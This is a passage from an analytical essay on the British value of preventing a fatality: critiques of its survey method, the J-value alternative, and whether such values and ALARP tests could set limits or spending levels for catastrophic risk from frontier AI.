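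A second objection concerns the utility functions. The calculation requires the amount respondents would pay to avoid an injury to be a lower bound on m_X, and the compensation they would accept for suffering it to be an upper bound. In about 30% of cases this is impossible, because the payment is at least as large as the compensation. Thomas and Vaughan also used the answers to calculate the wealth that each utility function implied. The results were very low, and the average for the same people differed depending on whether the question was about injury X or injury W.

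Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes, another of the original researchers, replied that inferring a person's wealth this way might not be legitimate, and that a different utility function could apply below some threshold of wealth. Thomas and Vaughan answered that joining two functions creates an unrealistic kink, as though people began to value money only once they reached the threshold.

The argument about wealth matters less than the space the papers give it suggests. The researchers needed a utility function only to find a point between what a person would pay and what they would accept, and a function can do that tolerably well without describing the person's whole fortune. The 30% of cases with no gap between those two amounts are a more serious problem, because there is no point to find. The divergence between the two estimates is the most damaging criticism, and the defenders' reported concession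 makes it hard to dispute that the estimates diverge. The divergence shows that the VPF is unreliable, but not that it is too low. Wolff and Orr had identified the underlying difficulty in a 2009 review, which is that anyone who had a trustworthy measure for validating the chained method could use that measure instead.

### The J-value

Thomas's alternative, the J-value (J for judgement), does not use surveys. It compares the cost of a safety measure with the most it would be reasonable to spend, given how much the measure increases life expectancy. Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, explain that this limit comes from a life-quality index, which rises with both life expectancy and the satisfaction people get from their income. Spending reaches the limit when the loss of income cancels out the gain in life expectancy. J is the actual cost divided by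 the limit, so a measure is justifiable if J is no more than 1.

In a simple form without discounting, the index is Q = X × G^(1 − ε), where X is remaining life expectancy, G is annual income and ε is risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra income loses its value. For small changes, Q stays constant if

(fraction of income given up) = (fractional gain in life expectancy) ÷ (1 − ε).

Suppose someone has an income of £30,000, 40 years to live and a risk aversion of 0.8. Removing a 1 in 1,000 risk of immediate death adds 0.04 years to their life expectancy, a gain of 0.1%. They could give up 0.5% of their income, or £150 a year, which comes to £6,000 over 40 years. Dividing that by the risk gives £6 million per death prevented.

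Thomas puts the British figure at £8.59 million, nearly four times HSE's. He and Waddington describe the method, the J-value, as fully objective and say that empirical data have validated it. It replaces an unreliable survey with a formula based partly on life expectancy and income, which are easier to measure than people's feelings about hypothetical injuries. But the result also depends heavily on risk aversion, which is not directly observable. Raising risk aversion from 0.8 to 0.9 in the example doubles the value to £12 million. The value rises without limit as risk aversion approaches 1, the level implied by the logarithmic function that, according to Thomas and Vaughan, the Treasury recommends.

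Jones-Lee and Chilton made a different objection in 2017, that the J-value counts only the total gain in life expectancy and so can't reflect a preference for being safer now rather than later. A person aged 40 has about a 14 in 10,000 chance of dying in the coming year, and at 80 the annual risk will be about 660 in 10,000. Halving the risk at 80 adds about six times as much to life expectancy as halving it at 40, even allowing for the chance of dying before 80, but the person might still prefer to be safer at 40.

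Thomas and Waddington reply that the later reduction is about 40 times as large and would cost far more to achieve. For reductions of equal size, their method favours the earlier one. By their figures, a cut of about 6 in 10,000 adds nearly ten days to life expectancy if it comes at age 40 but little more than a day if it comes at 80. This is correct, but it doesn't settle whether two measures with the same cost and total gain are equally valuable when one takes effect decades later. People seem to disagree about that. In two studies that Chilton and colleagues cite, respondents were about evenly divided between different timings of the same gain.

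### A new British survey

The British VPF is more likely to be too low than too high, because it is defined as a mean and the researchers' exclusions and the Department's cautious final choice pulled the result below the mean. The American figures and the J-value are also higher, though neither measures British people's willingness to pay. The existing evidence doesn't show how much too low the VPF is.

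In 2011 a report for the Department for Transport by Spackman, Jones-Lee and others advised against carrying out a new survey soon. By 2020 both men had changed their position. With Chilton and colleagues, they recommended new research on a broadly representative sample in the scoping study for a group of departments that HSE had brought together. They pointed out that the 1997 data were over 20 years old and that the final data set included only 135 of the 167 respondents.

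A proposed new survey would estimate three values from the same people: the VPF, the value of a year of life, and the value of a quality-adjusted life year, which also takes account of health. Treasury guidance from 2018 valued the last two at £60,000 each, but published estimates for a year of life range from £216 to £230,113. The survey would again use a chained method, this time with illnesses or injuries lasting a year as the intermediate step.

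For example, a person might pay £1,000 for a cure and accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from the treatment, which implies a VPF of £1 million. If the person has 40 years left, that risk costs 0.04 years of life expectancy, so a year of life is worth £25,000. Discounting future years at 6% reduces the 40 years to about 15 and raises the value of each discounted year to about £67,000. HHS similarly divides its $14.1 million by 23.1 years, discounted at 3%, to get $611,000 (about £470,000) per year of life. At a 7% discount rate, the American value is $1,030,000.

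Using all three values would force officials to face a conflict they can now avoid. A single VPF gives the same value to preventing the death of someone with ten years to live and someone with fifty, while a single value per year makes the second worth five times as much before discounting. Chilton and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed VPF is inconsistent with a fixed value per year, and recommend sampling enough people of different ages to find out how the value of a year changes over a lifetime.

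Their plan still chains answers together, which is the feature that Thomas and Vaughan attacked. The scoping study acknowledges that chaining may magnify people's imprecision and create more outliers, and it calls for intensive piloting. It argues for trying again because the technique has improved. In earlier surveys up to about 20% of respondents refused to accept any risk of death for better health, compared with 3 to 5% in a later European study. The scoping study also cites a 2019 comparison in which the chained method gave more reliable values for adults than direct questions did, although that comparison found anomalies in the chained answers too. A new survey would need to include the consistency test that the 1997 study failed, and the researchers would need to decide in advance what they will do if the new survey fails it too.

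## Can these figures set limits on risk from AI?

Anyone applying British safety practice to AI could use a limit on tolerable risk, the ALARP test, or a money value for each death prevented (the VPF). A limit could rule an AI system out, while ALARP and the VPF would affect only how much its developer must spend on safety. Researchers have proposed both limits and ALARP for AI. Economists have applied the American value of a statistical life (VSL) to it, but nobody seems to have proposed using the British VPF.

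### Limits on risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) set out an early framework for "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose systems. It defines a risk threshold as a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. For example, a risk threshold might cap the increase in the yearly probability that terrorists acquire a biological weapon, while a capability threshold might apply once a model can guide a novice through making one.

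They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A developer would choose a risk threshold, map the steps by which a model could cause harm, and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. But developers should not rely on the risk threshold alone, because there is little data on past incidents and risk estimates therefore depend heavily on modelling and expert judgment. Tests of a model's abilities are considerably more reliable. A strict risk limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates.

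Someone still has to choose the limit. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied limits from other industries or countries, and few had derived them from a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators, an exception, worked out from aviation how much benefit, measured by company revenues, should accompany each expected death. This method would suit AI badly because revenues leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

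Copying a limit from another field is no easier, because existing limits differ enormously. One British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident killing 1,000 people, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations allows 1 in a billion.

Even HSE's own limits conflict when applied to AI. Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 10,000 people in Britain. The expected toll would be one death a year, so if all of the roughly 70 million residents were equally exposed, each would face a 1 in 70 million annual risk, far inside HSE's broadly acceptable region. But extending the risk limit line in HSE's withdrawn guidance for major industrial sites to 10,000 deaths gives a limit of 1 in a million a year, which the system exceeds by a factor of 100. HSE never intended the line for this purpose.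 A regulator would have to decide which kind of limit suits AI, and whether it covers one model, one company or the whole industry.

Developers have not settled on numbers either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed the policies in which twelve developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. None stated a tolerance that combined probability with severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For some kinds of misuse, xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept.

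Regulators do not appear to have set numerical limits on risk from AI. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin. But it lets them express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate", instead of numbers. The EU AI Act's numerical threshold, 10²⁵ operations of training computation, identifies models that need closer scrutiny and is only a rough proxy for risk. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so what the law enforces depends on what the developer wrote. By contrast, government agencies define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power and aviation, as Behrens and Özcan note in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

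### Applying the ALARP test

The closest British example concerns a much narrower kind of AI. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include HSE staff, studies an image classifier that finds defects in X-ray pictures of welds. It compares the classifier with a human inspector, assumed to be perfect, and with a hybrid in which the inspector checks only pictures that the classifier marks as showing one of two serious defects. For a sound weld, the expected cost was £44 with the hybrid and £350 with the inspector. For a cracked weld, it was £3,441 with the hybrid and £1,350 with the inspector, because the classifier sometimes passes a crack as sound. If the three types of defect are equally common, the hybrid is cheaper overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

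The weld inspection paper treats the risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. This is an ordinary cost-benefit test, without the gross disproportion that *Edwards* requires. The paper also doesn't value deaths separately. It puts the average cost of a weld failure at about £97,500, less than a twentieth of HSE's value for one death. Adding the VPF and a disproportion factor would favour the human inspector more often.

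The method works for welds because 246 test pictures show how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, but nobody can test a general-purpose model against a sample of catastrophes. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) nevertheless propose using ALARP in safety cases for frontier AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem because a developer may stop reducing the risk when the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

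ALARP can't set a limit on risk from AI without a finite value for the harm. If the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any reduction in its probability, and no cost is disproportionate. A value per death would make the harm finite. At HSE's £2,264,000, the deaths of 8 billion people come to about £18 quadrillion, so cutting the annual probability of extinction by 1 in a billion would be worth about £18 million a year. The developer could then compare that with the cost of the reduction, although it's unclear whether the value means anything on such a scale.

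A regulator could apply much of ALARP without such a calculation. Most British judgments rely on good practice. AI has few settled standards, but a regulator can compare developers with each other. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18%, but a developer that matched the best commitment among the twelve on every point would score 54%. A regulator could ask each company why it has not adopted a safeguard that a competitor already uses. The regulator would need evidence of what companies actually do, since the scores cover only written commitments.

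The VPF would matter for safeguards that go beyond good practice. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a safeguard would halve the 1 in 10,000 annual chance of an event killing 10,000 people. It would prevent half a statistical fatality a year, a benefit of £1.13 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer might have to spend up to £11.3 million a year. The result changes in proportion to the estimated probability:

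| Annual probability without the safeguard | Annual benefit | Spending limit at a factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | £113,200 | £1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | £1.13 million | £11.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | £11.3 million | £113 million |

If the safeguard costs £20 million a year, the developer could refuse it on the central estimate but would have to adopt it if the true probability were ten times higher. HSE expects companies to allow for this kind of uncertainty when they argue against a measure, so ALARP can require more when the size of the risk is more uncertain. If a developer followed the same approach and its probability estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, it would have a convincing case for refusal only if the safeguard cost more than £113 million a year.

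HSE also counts only the duty holder's own costs in an ALARP test, so the test would leave out the benefits that the public loses when a company delays a model, which are central to arguments about AI. A full social cost-benefit analysis would include them. If the safeguard delayed medical advances that would have saved 100 people, the loss would be worth £226 million at HSE's value, 20 times the central spending limit in the example. A developer could count its own losses from the delay, but the oil platform comparison doesn't fit well because oil left in the field keeps most of its value, while a model may be obsolete in a year.

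### Jones's argument for spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) uses an American VSL of $10 million to ask how much society should spend on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. Spread over 20 years, that would be about 6% of GDP a year if the spending removed the whole risk.

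Jones then builds a model that allows for spending being only partly effective. People give up some consumption for ten years, after which a single event may kill everyone. The probability is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP halves the removable part, and each further year's worth halves what is left. If k is total spending in years of GDP, then

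risk of extinction = 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−k).

The model also assumes that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the one before. It places no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives a wide range:

| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year |
| --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
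| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Event comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including an initial risk from 0 to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce, and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put that 1% at more than $310 billion a year and described the right amount as "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

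The large percentages fail the test that Jones begins with. At Jones's figure of $85,000 for output per head, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but compares it with the consumption given up in one year, when the spending lasts for ten.

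Counting the sacrifice in all ten years reduces optimal spending in the baseline to zero. With the other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. Using HSE's value instead of the American one, adjusted for lower British incomes, raises that threshold to a little over 5%. Some experts put the risk that high. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The first safeguards might also be much more effective than the model assumes, because current spending is so low. Spending more could therefore still be justified, but only with a higher risk than in Jones's baseline or safeguards that achieve more for the money.

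Another objection is that other ways of saving lives cost far less. Charities recommended by GiveWell, which assesses charities' cost-effectiveness, can save a life in a poor country for roughly $5,000, one two-thousandth of Jones's $10 million. The best reply is that the VSL measures what people would pay for their own safety, and is the maximum a safety measure should cost per life saved. The same objection would rule out most American road safety schemes. AI safeguards may also cost far less than this maximum. A $1 billion programme would match $5,000 per life if it reduced the chance of all 8 billion people dying by 1 in 40,000. But nobody could confirm such a reduction, whereas researchers can count malaria deaths.

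Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead, so the model gives a level of spending but no limit on tolerable risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) derives a limit. In its model, a planner who weighs the benefits of transformative AI against extinction would accept a one-off, immediate extinction risk only if it were below 0.28%. Few safety regulators have tried to derive a limit so systematically, but the result depends on assumptions about future growth that are as uncertain as the risk itself.

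### From small risks to catastrophe

The VPF and the VSL apply only to very small changes in risk. The largest reduction in the 1982 British survey was 7 in 100,000, and a 1% risk is over 140 times as large. The £18 quadrillion value for everyone's death is around 200 times the world's annual output, so it can't be what anyone would pay.

Scaling these figures down to tiny probabilities is also disputed. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, discusses a calculation in which the American judge Richard Posner valued each life at only $50,000. He argued that willingness to pay is not proportional to risk. *The Black Hole Case* argues that a life is worth the same however likely its loss, and uses $5 million, which gives $30 quadrillion for 6 billion people. That argument is reasonable as a moral claim, but it abandons the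 original justification for the figure, which was that people had shown what they would pay.

A willingness-to-pay figure suits a road scheme, where taxpayers buy safety for themselves. A catastrophe caused by an AI company would mostly kill people who had no say in the risk and no share in the profits, so it may be fairer to ask how much compensation they would require to accept the risk. In the 1997 study, people wanted over six times as much to accept the non-fatal injury as they would pay to cure it, so a value based on compensation could be far higher than the VPF.

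Many of the victims might also live in poorer countries. If the value of safety rises in proportion to income, as the British and American governments assume, preventing the death of someone with a tenth of the average British income is worth about £226,000. A developer could then justify spending ten times as much to protect Britons as to protect the same number of people with that income. Using one value for everyone avoids this, and Britain already uses the same VPF for its rich and poor. But choosing a single value is a decision about fairness, which evidence on willingness to pay can't settle.

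Extinction would also prevent future people from existing, and surveys of personal risk don't measure that loss. Jones allows for it by adding the value of one future generation, equal in number to the present population, but there is no agreed reason to stop at one. The loss of future people could outweigh everything else in the calculation for extinction, though it hardly matters for an event that kills 10,000 people.

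### Why state a value at all?

Ziosi and colleagues regard cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions like these, where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. A precise figure can also make a guess look like a measurement. But Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers who state no risk tolerance still set one through the safeguards they choose, though most outsiders cannot see it. They want developers to state their tolerance as a probability and a severity, and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis.

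Suppose the imaginary safeguard costs £5 million a year and the developer refuses it. If the developer accepts the central estimate, it is unwilling to pay £10 million to prevent one statistical fatality, although ALARP with a factor of 10 would require up to £22.6 million. But it may instead believe that the event is much less likely, or that the safeguard wouldn't work. Outsiders who see only the refusal can't tell which explanation is right. If the developer had to publish its figures, engineers could challenge its probability and its estimate of the safeguard's effect, and the public could challenge its value per death.
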